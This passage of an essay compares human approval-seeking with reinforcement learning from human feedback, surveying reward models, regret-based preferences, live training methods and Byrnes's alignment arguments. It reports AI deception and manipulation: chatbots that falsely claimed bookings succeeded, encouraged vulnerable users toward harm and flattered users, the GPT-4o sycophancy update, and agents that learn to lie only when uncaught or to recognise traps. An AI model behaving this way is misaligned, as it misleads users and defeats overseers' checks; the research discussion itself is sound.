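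change = step size × (1 − predicted probability of the actual choice)

With a step size of 0.5, A's score rises by 0.37 to 1.37 and B's falls by 0.37 to 1.63, so the predicted chance of choosing A rises to 43%. If the person had chosen B, which the model had rated more likely, the scores would have changed by only 0.13. After many such comparisons, the model can also score replies that nobody has judged.

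Developers then train the policy to produce outputs with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, write out the objective. For a single reply, it comes down to maximising the average of

r(reply) − α × log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply))

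Here π(reply) is the probability that the policy gives this reply, π_ref(reply) is its probability under the reference policy, and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the reference policy gives replies A and B equally often, and A's score is 1 higher than B's. With α at 1, the best policy gives A 73% of the time. With α at 10 it gives A 52% of the time, and with α at 0.1 it gives A more than 99.99% of the time.

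The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only for outputs like the ones people compared. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards unfamiliar outputs that score highly but that people would dislike, and nobody would be rating outputs during training to correct this. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, using the link between scores and probabilities instead of a separate reward model.

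Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that someone comparing two bad outputs can call them equally good but has no way to call them both bad. The formula has the same limitation. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its predictions. A trainer with a punishment key can at least show that a move was bad.

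### Comparisons gathered during learning

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that made this approach popular, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected comparisons throughout training rather than all in advance. The agent practised the task while people compared clips of it lasting one or two seconds and a program kept refitting the reward model to their choices. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

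On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that learned from the task's true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, it beat the comparable conventional algorithm because people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a written reward, using 900 of their own comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

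Christiano and colleagues then tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. As the agents improved, they reached situations that the early clips had not covered, where the reward model was unreliable.

A program made the comparisons in this test, always favouring the clip with more true reward. The damage therefore came from judging only the agent's early behaviour, not from people changing their standards or responding to the agent.

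Kharyal and colleagues call feedback "offline" when it comes from a fixed dataset, and "online" when people keep labelling the agent's behaviour as it learns. The 2017 system was online by this definition, but less live than TAMER or COACH, because the program selected which clips people saw and their judgements affected the agent only after the program had refitted the reward model. Live and offline training therefore differ by degree, depending on how soon a judgement changes the agent and whether the person who made it sees the change.

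### What a preference measures

When people compare clips rather than single replies, the reward model usually scores each step, and the program adds up the scores for each clip. This assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead judge the quality of the decisions in each clip.

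Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for every step it takes until it reaches its destination. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so a model of human preferences based on reward predicts that people will be evenly split, although nearly everyone would presumably prefer the first clip.

Knox and colleagues explain this by regret, which measures how far a decision falls short of the best one available:

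regret = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

V*(s) is the return from state s if the van makes the best possible decisions, and Q*(s, a) is the return if it takes action a first and then makes the best decisions. Each step away from the destination lowers the return by 1 and adds another step to the journey, which lowers it by 1 again, so its regret is 2. The clip of the van driving away has a total regret of 4, and the other clip has none. With this difference, the formula for choices gives a 98% chance that a person will prefer the clip of the van driving towards its destination.

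COACH treats feedback as a measure of advantage, which compares an action with the agent's current policy. Regret is advantage with its sign reversed, measured against the best possible policy instead. When a beginner makes a mediocre move that is better than usual, the move has positive advantage and so merits praise, but its regret is the same whoever makes it.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk and taught them a version of the delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Most steps cost a dollar or two, though coins and roadblocks could change this. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred to hit a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

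The regret model predicted these preferences better. It gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the model based on reward and 50% for guessing. (These are geometric means, calculated from the paper's average losses.) The gap is modest, but the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, although both models led to near-optimal driving when there were many.

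The participants had practised the game and knew exactly what everything in it was worth. Someone who doesn't know a task well may be unable to recognise the best decision, and might judge by results instead. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that people's choices moved closer to a particular preference model after they were trained to use it. Changing the wording of the question also helped, but only some of the effects were statistically significant. So regret may describe well how informed people choose by default, but developers can partly choose what a preference measures.

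### When a program adds up advantages

If preferences reflect regret, the scores that developers fit to them estimate advantage rather than reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when a program adds up these scores as if they were rewards.

This does no harm if the scores are exact. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0 relative to the best possible policy, and every other action has a negative advantage. So no loop can earn a positive total, and the best policy is the same for any discount factor γ.

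But comparisons between clips of equal length determine only the differences between scores. The fitting program can add any constant to all of them and predict people's choices equally well. In the van example, a step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2. With γ at 1, the constant determines whether the van ever arrives:

| Constant added to every score | Step forward | Step back | Total for one step each way | What the van does |
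|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Drives to the destination |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Drives to the destination |
| 1.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | Goes back and forth forever |

This is the same positive circuit that generous trainers created in the maze, but here the extra praise is an accident of how the program fitted the scores.

Knox and colleagues checked this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. In each of 1,080 runs, they compared an agent that added up the learned scores with one that took the action with the highest score. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the best available loop had a positive or negative total score and whether the task was one the agent should finish.

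One remedy is to include clips that continue after the task has ended, when nothing more happens and the score is 0. This gives the other scores a fixed reference point. In the experiments, it brought the best score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Christiano and colleagues had avoided much of the problem by hiding the ends of games from their agents, which made each game a continuing task, though they did this to stop the endings from giving away the goal.

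The simplest remedy is to take the action with the highest score and never add scores up, as TAMER does. Knox and colleagues point out that chatbot developers were already doing the equivalent by treating each reply as a complete task, with γ set to 0, even though a conversation has many turns. The paper calls this "an unexplained decision" if the scores are rewards, but it makes sense if they are advantages, because the reply with the highest advantage is the best.

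A chatbot trained this way has no incentive to repeat a loop of behaviour over several replies. Developers could bring that incentive back by adding up the same scores over a whole conversation, because a chatbot might then score more by prolonging the conversation than by settling the user's question.

Kim and colleagues apply regret to the steps in a language model's reasoning. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and what the alternatives were. They define regret as the gap between the best achievable result and the result the model that wrote the solution would probably reach. The same unfinished proof therefore has higher regret if the model that wrote it usually gets the remaining steps wrong. This makes their measure more like policy-dependent feedback than the regret measure in the delivery game is.

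The method consistently improved results on mathematics tests and human preference datasets. This shows that regret is a useful assumption for training, but it isn't direct evidence of how people judge reasoning. The training is offline because it uses comparisons that people or AI evaluators have already made.

### Live scores after the trainer has left

GUIDE trains an agent with live human feedback, then continues training without the human trainer. In the first stage, the program adds the trainer's mouse ratings to the task reward and trains the agent to maximise the combined reward, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, it applies each rating to the agent's behaviour two seconds earlier in the bowling game and one second earlier in the treasure hunt and the chase. After the trainer leaves, a model that has learned to predict the ratings supplies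 them instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE with 50 people who knew nothing about the algorithm or the games. Each gave up to ten minutes of feedback per game, and the agents then trained for another ten minutes on predicted ratings. In bowling, GUIDE was only slightly better than the same algorithm without a trainer. In the two maze games, it raised the success rate by up to 30% for the 15 people who scored best on cognitive tests, and reached the level of the conventional algorithms in half the time. The average for all 50 was also well above the result without a trainer.

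In the treasure hunt and the chase, the task's own reward would have prevented the agent from circling to collect praise. Every step subtracted 1 point and a rating could add at most 1, so no loop could earn a positive total. Without this penalty, an agent that adds up live praise with γ at 0.99 might be expected to circle, as the Kermitbot robots did in the episodic maze.

The agents in both stages learned from scores. *Pref-GUIDE* tested whether the second stage would work better with comparisons derived from the ratings that the same 50 people had already given. The program took ten consecutive ratings, covering about five seconds, and compared every pair, which produced 45 comparisons. It counted two ratings as a tie if they differed by less than 5% of the scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, a moment rated 0.6 beats one rated 0.2 but ties with one rated 0.55. The program then fitted a reward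 model to these comparisons in the usual way.

After the live stage, agents trained without a person for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other two games. Comparisons worked better than scores in all three games for the 15 people with the best cognitive scores, but slightly worse in the treasure hunt across all 50 people.

Another version fitted a separate reward model to each person's comparisons, labelled each pair with all 50 models, and trained a new model on the average label. This version did best in every game, with either group of people. In the two maze games, its agents beat those trained on rewards hand-written by experts. Simply pooling everybody's data worked less well in these games, perhaps because people had given similar behaviour conflicting ratings.

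The first of these results comes closest to directly comparing the two kinds of signal, because it uses the same feedback from the same people for both. It suggests that a careful trainer's ratings are more reliable as comparisons between nearby moments than as scores. Converting the ratings into comparisons discards how pleased the trainer was overall during those five seconds, and the agents did better without that information. This would make sense if trainers' standards shifted during the session. The result for the averaged version is harder to interpret, because each agent also benefited from 49 other people's feedback.

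However, nobody in the study compared two clips, and people might have judged differently if they had seen them side by side. All the feedback was also live, so the study can't show whether feedback is better given during learning or beforehand. Christiano and colleagues' test with early comparisons does vary the timing, but a program made the comparisons instead of people. A full test would have the same people train one agent live and compare clips in advance to train another.

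Studies also disagree about which kind of judgement is easier to give. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. When the researchers fitted reward models to simulated feedback, comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people found that rating single clips took less effort than comparing two, and they succeeded more often when rating.

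The R4 method learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". To allow for changing standards, it divides poor behaviour into fine grades early in training and merges them once the agent improves. R4 beat an older rating-based method in a study with human raters, but the study did not compare ratings with preferences.

### Language models trained on users' reactions

Chatbot users seldom see two replies to compare. They may click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, and they are usually using the chatbot for some purpose other than training it. These reactions are free to developers and show what a particular user likes, whereas paid raters stand in for users in general.

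*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a language model might learn from such reactions. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the simulated users talked to the latest version of the model and rated its replies, and the researchers then retrained it on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations. This loop is live in that people, or simulated users, keep judging the model's current behaviour. But the model doesn't change during a conversation, and the user who gave a rating may never see its effect.

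Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- When a booking failed, the model learned to tell the user that it had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The users could not see the error and gave negative feedback if the model mentioned it.
- When users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, the model learned to encourage them.
- When users were undecided about something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
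- When users expressed political opinions, it learned to agree strongly, however extreme they were.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then repeated the experiment about harmful desires with a mixture of users. Most rewarded good advice, but a minority, whom the researchers described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from information about their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice, which earned more reward than treating everyone alike.

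Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can learn what pleases raters on average, but not what would sway a particular rater. Users reveal much more about themselves in conversation, and a chatbot can use that information to exploit them as well as to adapt to them.

The obvious safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. It also improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model's false claims that bookings had succeeded in the booking setting, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect.

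Williams and colleagues also let one model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, although training had not rewarded the reasoning. They compare this to motivated reasoning in people, but caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its reply.

The experiments show what can happen but don't estimate how often it does. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, no real users took part, and they describe one of the simulations as unrealistic. They did find similar effects in a second family of models, with up to 27 billion parameters. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the models didn't need to plan far ahead to manipulate anyone. MONA's designers acknowledged that short-sighted training is weak against this kind of manipulation.

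On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to its users. It began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had already been using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to shape the model's behaviour. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that this update added another reward based on that data, and that the changes weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal". The company said that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. A thumbs-up is more ambiguous, because people may give one for a correct answer or for a compliment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term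 feedback".

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's standard evaluations missed the problem and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". The company released it because users had liked it in A/B tests, in which different groups get different versions. These tests were unlikely to reveal the fault, because a model that has learned to please users in the short term will do well when similar users judge it over the short term.

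This loop was much slower than the one between a trainer and a robot. Willison (2025) notes that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates in the year or so since its launch. A thumbs-up, one of a vast number of reactions, might therefore take months to affect the model, and the user could not see what it had changed. Complaints after the release had a much quicker effect, but they worked by persuading OpenAI to restore the old version, not by training the new one.

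The GPT-4o update involved real users, but it was not a controlled experiment, and the explanation comes from the company itself. Williams and colleagues controlled what their models learned from, but they simulated the users. Both cases suggest that optimising for a user's immediate reaction can teach a model to please people even when this harms them.

OpenAI said it would respond by giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could reduce flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, but it would also reward a model for influencing how users feel over a longer period. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. When they trained over as many as ten turns, they saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but the training was too unstable to settle the question.

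## Which kind of training is closer to an approval drive

Live training seems closer to the human drive in how approval is given. A trainer watches a robot and presses a key, much as Zoe looks up from Ana's report and smiles, whereas a person who compares two chatbot replies may never see what the choice changed. But the human drive, as Byrnes describes it, also has features that live training lacks, and offline preference training reproduces one of them better than COACH does.

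| | Human approval drive | TAMER | COACH | Offline preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone react in real time? | Sometimes; often the person only imagines it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do standards shift with the learner's record? | Yes, because other people's standards do | The trainer's may, and the reward model catches up late | Yes, feedback measures improvement | No |
| Does learning continue? | Throughout life | As long as the trainer gives feedback | As long as the trainer gives feedback | Until training ends |
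| Does it matter who approves? | Yes, a great deal | No | No | No |
| Does imagined approval count? | Yes, as a reward | It guides choices but is not a reward | No | Yes, the reward model's prediction is the reward |
| What can earn approval? | Behaviour, thoughts and motives | Visible behaviour | Visible behaviour | The finished output |

The column for people follows Byrnes's theory, except that the evidence for shifting standards comes from experiments on how people train virtual dogs. Live training matches that column on more features, but the features don't matter equally.

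### A person who reacts

Approval depends on somebody thinking about the learner in particular. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suggests that an AI system programmed with a version of the drive could come to care about people's feelings by watching a great deal of online video, but would have to deal with live people to learn to want their approval. Offline preference training falls between the two. Raters judge what a chatbot wrote, but the chatbot gets no reaction from them until a developer has turned their choices into a reward model.

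Shifting standards favour COACH less clearly. Trainers expect more as a child or a robot improves, whatever method the learner uses. In COACH, the trainer makes the whole adjustment by giving less praise for what has become normal. Human learners may also make an adjustment of their own. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the approval that raised Ana's expectation of a peer from 0.5 to 0.6 would have raised an expectation of 0.9 by only 0.02. TAMER uses the same kind of rule when it moves its prediction towards the reward received, so it resembles human learning more closely here than the table suggests. The comparison is loose, because psychologists used the rule to model what people expect from their peers, not what they do to win approval.

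Whether learning continues matters more, and Byrnes sees a problem either way. Suppose trainers label an agent's behaviour as honest or dishonest, and the agent develops gut reactions from the labels. If the labels keep coming, the agent will eventually reach situations, such as ones involving new technology, where the trainers mislabel its behaviour, and it will learn from their mistakes. If the labels stop, the agent's understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they used to.

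Live training runs the first risk, and offline preference training runs the second. In a small example of labels going stale, the Pong agents that learned only from early comparisons ended up playing endless rallies. Byrnes tentatively prefers to keep updating, and points out that people already live this way. Live training is closer to the human case in this respect, but mostly in principle, because the trainers in these studies usually watched an agent for minutes, apart from Cobot's five months in LambdaMOO.

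### Whose approval counts

On Byrnes's account, the same smile is more rewarding from some people than from others. Suppose three people look equally pleased with Ana, so that p, the pleasure she sees in them, is 1 for each. Her boss, who raises her arousal to 0.9, gives her a reward of 0.9. A neighbour who raises it only to 0.3 gives her 0.3. A rival whom her brain classes as an enemy, with f at −1 and her arousal at 0.9, gives her −0.9. A robot trained with TAMER or COACH would record +1 from all three. Offline preference training usually merges many raters' choices into one reward model, which holds no record of who was pleased.

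Some programs distinguish between trainers. Cobot learned a separate policy for each user. Erskine and colleagues' program can take a "wrong" from an unreliable trainer as evidence that the move was good, which looks a little like the change of sign for an enemy. But the program does this because it estimates that the trainer is usually mistaken, whereas Ana would dislike pleasing her rival even if the rival were an excellent judge of reports. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to recognise users who were easy to please and behaved differently towards them, but a good rating counted the same from everyone.

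This selectiveness can be a weakness in people. One reader of Byrnes's essays wrote that they had chosen a fictional type to replace the imagined person whose approval they sought. They said they had been "pathologically selfless" and now felt proud of acting in their own interest. This is one anonymous account, but it fits the theory. No robot in the live training studies could do the same, because it could not choose who gave it feedback.

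### Approval that nobody gives

COACH has nothing that corresponds to imagined approval. A TAMER agent uses its model of the trainer to predict approval before every action, as Ana might ask herself what Zoe would think. VI-TAMER, the far-sighted program that controlled Kermitbot, also treats the model's predictions as rewards and adds them up. Offline preference training uses predictions as rewards too. Nobody reads most of the replies a chatbot produces during this training, so nearly all the approval it receives is predicted.

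Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, used a similar mechanism to explain how children might keep their parents' values. In their model, a caregiver's feedback trains an "internal social reward" model, which supplies rewards when the caregiver is absent. In simulations, these rewards kept agents from unlearning what the caregiver had taught them and helped them on tasks unlike those they had trained on. The researchers also studied what happens when the learner internalises the feedback incompletely, and compared the result to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

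The simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not that children use it. They also suggest that an agent can use both live feedback and a reward model, learning first from a person and then from its memory of that person. GUIDE has the same two stages, since it later replaces the trainer with a model of the trainer's ratings.

Imagined approval, however, can come earlier than a reward model's score. *Social drives 1* points out that people can get a reward merely by thinking, which is rare in machine learning. A chatbot's reward model usually scores a reply after the chatbot has written it, while Ana can enjoy imagining Zoe's approval of a report that Ana has only planned.

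Byrnes uses this to explain how people stick to long projects. In one of his examples, an 18-year-old who wants to be a doctor in 15 years signs up for a chemistry class. The distant reward could hardly explain this by itself. Even if a reward lost only 0.1% of its value each day, one 15 years away would count for about 0.4% of an immediate one, and the student has never experienced being a doctor. Byrnes thinks the student is almost always responding to an immediate reward, the pride of being someone who is going to be a doctor. If so, people finish long projects partly the way a TAMER agent gets through a maze, because each step already looks good to an imagined observer. He probably overstates the case, since a person saving for a car, another of his examples, could also enjoy imagining the drive with nobody watching.

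In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes argues that the timing of the imagined observer's verdict matters a great deal. (IDA is a training scheme that Paul Christiano proposed.) Suppose Alex is proud of being honest because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest, and if all he wanted was the praise, this would be a good plan. But Alex has to think about the plan before he can carry it out, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it. The plan therefore feels bad, and Alex drops it unless something else outweighs the feeling.

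Byrnes takes the underlying distinction from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. An agent that tries to maximise a person's evaluation has a reason to manipulate that person. That reason disappears if the agent instead chooses plans by how the person would judge them now, because the person would reject a plan to manipulate them.

TAMER has roughly the second structure, because it gives no weight to the praise it might get later by changing the trainer's mind. But it learns to predict praise from past keypresses, so if a trick has earned praise before, it will predict praise for that trick. The imagined Hugh is harder to fool than a reward model fitted to keypresses or comparisons, because he knows everything Alex knows about the plan, while the model's training data reflect only what the trainers could see.

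### The hidden reward button

Byrnes bases an objection to the whole comparison on this difference. Suppose someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice their robot following the rules. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes argues that the robot would acquire a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with a deceptive and ruthless undercurrent, rather than the pride people take in following rules. The button has to be hidden in this example because a robot that could see it would presumably come to want it pressed, and would eventually seize it.

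In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible behaviour or the state of the world. He says almost every reward in the research literature is of this kind, including the scores from preference-trained reward models, which depend only on the text a chatbot produces. Human reward in TAMER and COACH is also behaviorist, since the trainer can judge only what the robot visibly does.

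With such a reward, as Byrnes notes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, punishing an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught. Suppose each lie gains a robot 1 point, and its trainer catches 80% of lies and takes away 2 points for each. The robot then loses 0.6 points per lie on average, so if it can't predict which lies the trainer will catch, it learns not to lie. But it gains 1 point from a lie that escapes notice and loses 1 point from a lie that the trainer catches, so a smarter robot can learn to tell the two apart and lie only when it won't be caught. The rule "don't get caught" fits all the rewards the robot has received, including those for the 20% of lies that escaped notice, which don't fit the rule "don't lie".

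Byrnes doesn't think better detection would solve the problem. Developers can set traps that look like chances to break the rules unseen, and punish the agent for taking them, but he thinks this teaches the agent to recognise traps. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts but would still walk out if a riot left the guards dead and the front door open. He also rejects the hope that training will favour "don't lie" because it is the simpler rule. Game-playing programs can already learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue, so a capable agent could learn an exception for lies that nobody will discover.

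On his theory, pride works differently because the brain's reward function responds to the person's own thoughts. If someone wants to deceive a friend, their own brain may react to the thought with something like the friend's disapproval, even if they don't act on it and the friend doesn't notice. The robot with the hidden button has no counterpart to this reaction, and neither does an agent trained with TAMER, COACH or offline preference training.

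A live trainer may still have a small advantage, since people are often bad at hiding their intentions and an agent might be too. A trainer might see a robot edge towards a forbidden cell and turn back whenever someone looked up, which a person rating finished trips could miss. This advantage would shrink as agents got better at hiding their intentions.

The argument applies to agents that can plan ahead and work out what people can see. Kermitbot could not want anyone to notice it, because its program had a map of the maze and a table of expected rewards but no representation of people or where they were looking. Byrnes acknowledges that his argument may not hold even for more capable agents, since reinforcement learning does not always find the strategy that earns the most reward. The chatbots that hid failed bookings from simulated users behaved as he would predict, but we can't tell from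 their behaviour what, if anything, they wanted.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that language models already behave in many ways like people who want to deserve approval. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to the human writing they learned to imitate. He argues that preference training has not made them ruthless because it is a weak form of reinforcement learning that mostly makes replies more polite and relevant, and because it does little to encourage planning beyond the current task. In 2025 he worried that heavier reinforcement learning would dilute what models had absorbed from people, but in July 2026 he was still arguing that language models owe most of their abilities to imitation.

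Pessimists answer that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he expects artificial general intelligence to come from a different kind of system. If he is right about imitation, the most human-like approval-seeking in any machine comes from imitating human writing rather than from live or offline feedback. A chatbot may act like someone who is proud of being honest because it learned from the writing of people who were, and preference training then adjusts a disposition it already had.

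Another reply is that programmers could make rewards depend on an agent's thoughts, as some already do. For example, a curiosity reward encourages an agent to seek out things that are new to it, so the reward depends on what the agent already knows. But Byrnes says that curiosity makes an agent harder to align, so making rewards depend on an agent's thoughts is not enough by itself to align it.

His own objection also seems to apply here. If a program rewards thoughts that look sincere, an agent may learn to make its thoughts look sincere. One reader of *6 reasons* raised a similar worry about an internal source of approval, and suggested that people can't easily cheat theirs because they can't edit their own minds. An AI system might be able to edit its own.

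Human approval-seeking may also be less different from the robot's than Byrnes suggests. People flatter, hide their mistakes and take credit for other people's work. Sznycer (2019) argues in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* that natural selection shaped pride and shame to manage how much others value us. In this account, pride encourages achievements that raise this value, and shame limits the damage when discrediting information gets out. If that is right, much of the human approval drive also responds to what other people find out.

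Byrnes accepts part of this. In his theory, the drive also produces an ordinary desire to impress people, which can itself lead to scheming. In *Notes on technical alignment*, he has an imaginary pessimist and optimist argue about his own honesty. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught. An AI system powerful enough never to be caught would lack this restraint. The optimist answers that Byrnes dreads getting caught even by people who wouldn't much mind the lie, yet is hardly bothered when he annoys someone by disagreeing openly, as long as he is confident he is right. The optimist concludes that Byrnes must be protecting his idea of himself as honest rather than his popularity.

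This is one man's introspection, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most. A reader suggested that even his calm about disagreement might depend on expecting others to eventually agree with him.

If the human drive for approval includes flattery and concealment, an agent that learns to flatter its trainer models part of that drive fairly well. Sycophantic chatbots resemble people in front of an audience whose opinion matters to them. Approval training has been much less successful at reproducing what people do out of pride when they are sure nobody will ever know.

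### Proposals to build the drive into AI

Byrnes doesn't expect future reinforcement-learning agents to acquire an approval drive by accident. Programmers would have to write it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how.

Christiano's approval-directed agents were an earlier attempt to build a person's judgement into an agent's decisions. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the overseer's ratings are hypothetical, so he can be assumed to have powerful computers, many assistants and plenty of time. Demski pointed out that in practice the agent would need a learned substitute for the overseer, which might differ from the real one. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects other doubts. An agent that takes the action with the highest predicted approval is still maximising a score, and it might behave like any other agent that pursues a goal.

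Byrnes's *Notes*, published in July 2026, starts from the assumption that somebody has built a general AI system that learns as the brain does, and asks what reward function it should have. His answer borrows from his theory of people:

- The system needs concepts of human emotions, labelled so that the reward function can tell when it is thinking about someone's feelings.
- It has to pay attention to people, so programmers should probably make attending to them rewarding in itself.
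- It should then receive reward when it thinks that people are happy, and especially when they seem pleased with the system itself.

He would fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", so that the system never enjoyed anyone's suffering. Programmers could also choose whom it admires by using software that recognises particular people on video, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire.

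However, Byrnes is wary of relying on the approval of chosen people. Whenever a system earns Hugh's approval, Hugh expresses approval, but only some of these cases involve real honesty. Byrnes also thinks that "coming across as honest" is easier to learn than honesty, because people's immediate reactions depend on how the system comes across. A system that wanted immediate approval would flatter people, and one that wanted their eventual approval would try to brainwash them.

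Byrnes prefers to start from something the system likes for its own sake. A man who loves the taste of wine tends to admire other wine enthusiasts, and so becomes proud of his own expertise. Similarly, a system that innately disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain them truthfully, and take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes would still have it seek some approval from real people, partly because this can encourage respect for what others want. He hopes for a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" that would tell people unwelcome facts about the dangers of AI. He calls this his favourite plan, but says he also hates it and expects it to fail.

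One of Byrnes's readers suspected that friendship and enmity grow out of the same process, so a system with the first would tend to develop the second. Byrnes has a related worry that leaving out a major human emotion could spoil the system's ability to simulate how other people feel. A reader of the March essay asked what would happen if AI systems got their approval from one another instead of from people.

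Another reader proposed making AI systems risk-averse, so that they would accept a small, certain payment rather than gamble on seizing power. Byrnes replied that the same caution would lead them to give advice that sounds good, since people might reject advice that is correct but unwelcome. The reader thought the problem would disappear if people trusted the AI to act without checking its plans. Byrnes answered that the AI could then take what it wanted.

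The objection most relevant to live training is that Alex gets no feedback to correct the Hugh in his head if that imagined Hugh drifts away from what is actually good. The reader who raised this also said that people in fields such as philosophy, where good work is hard to judge, seem to want the approval of living colleagues rather than imaginary ones. Byrnes replied that he only had to show that a brain can work this way. Some people do act on pride even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it.

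Byrnes imagines a pessimist who argues that people start to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power, which suggests that even people whose pride is sincere need occasional contact with someone who might catch them doing wrong. An imaginary optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, stayed "pretty sane and humble", and that programmers might be able to adjust whatever makes people need such contact. Byrnes ends up thinking that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set up the system correctly.
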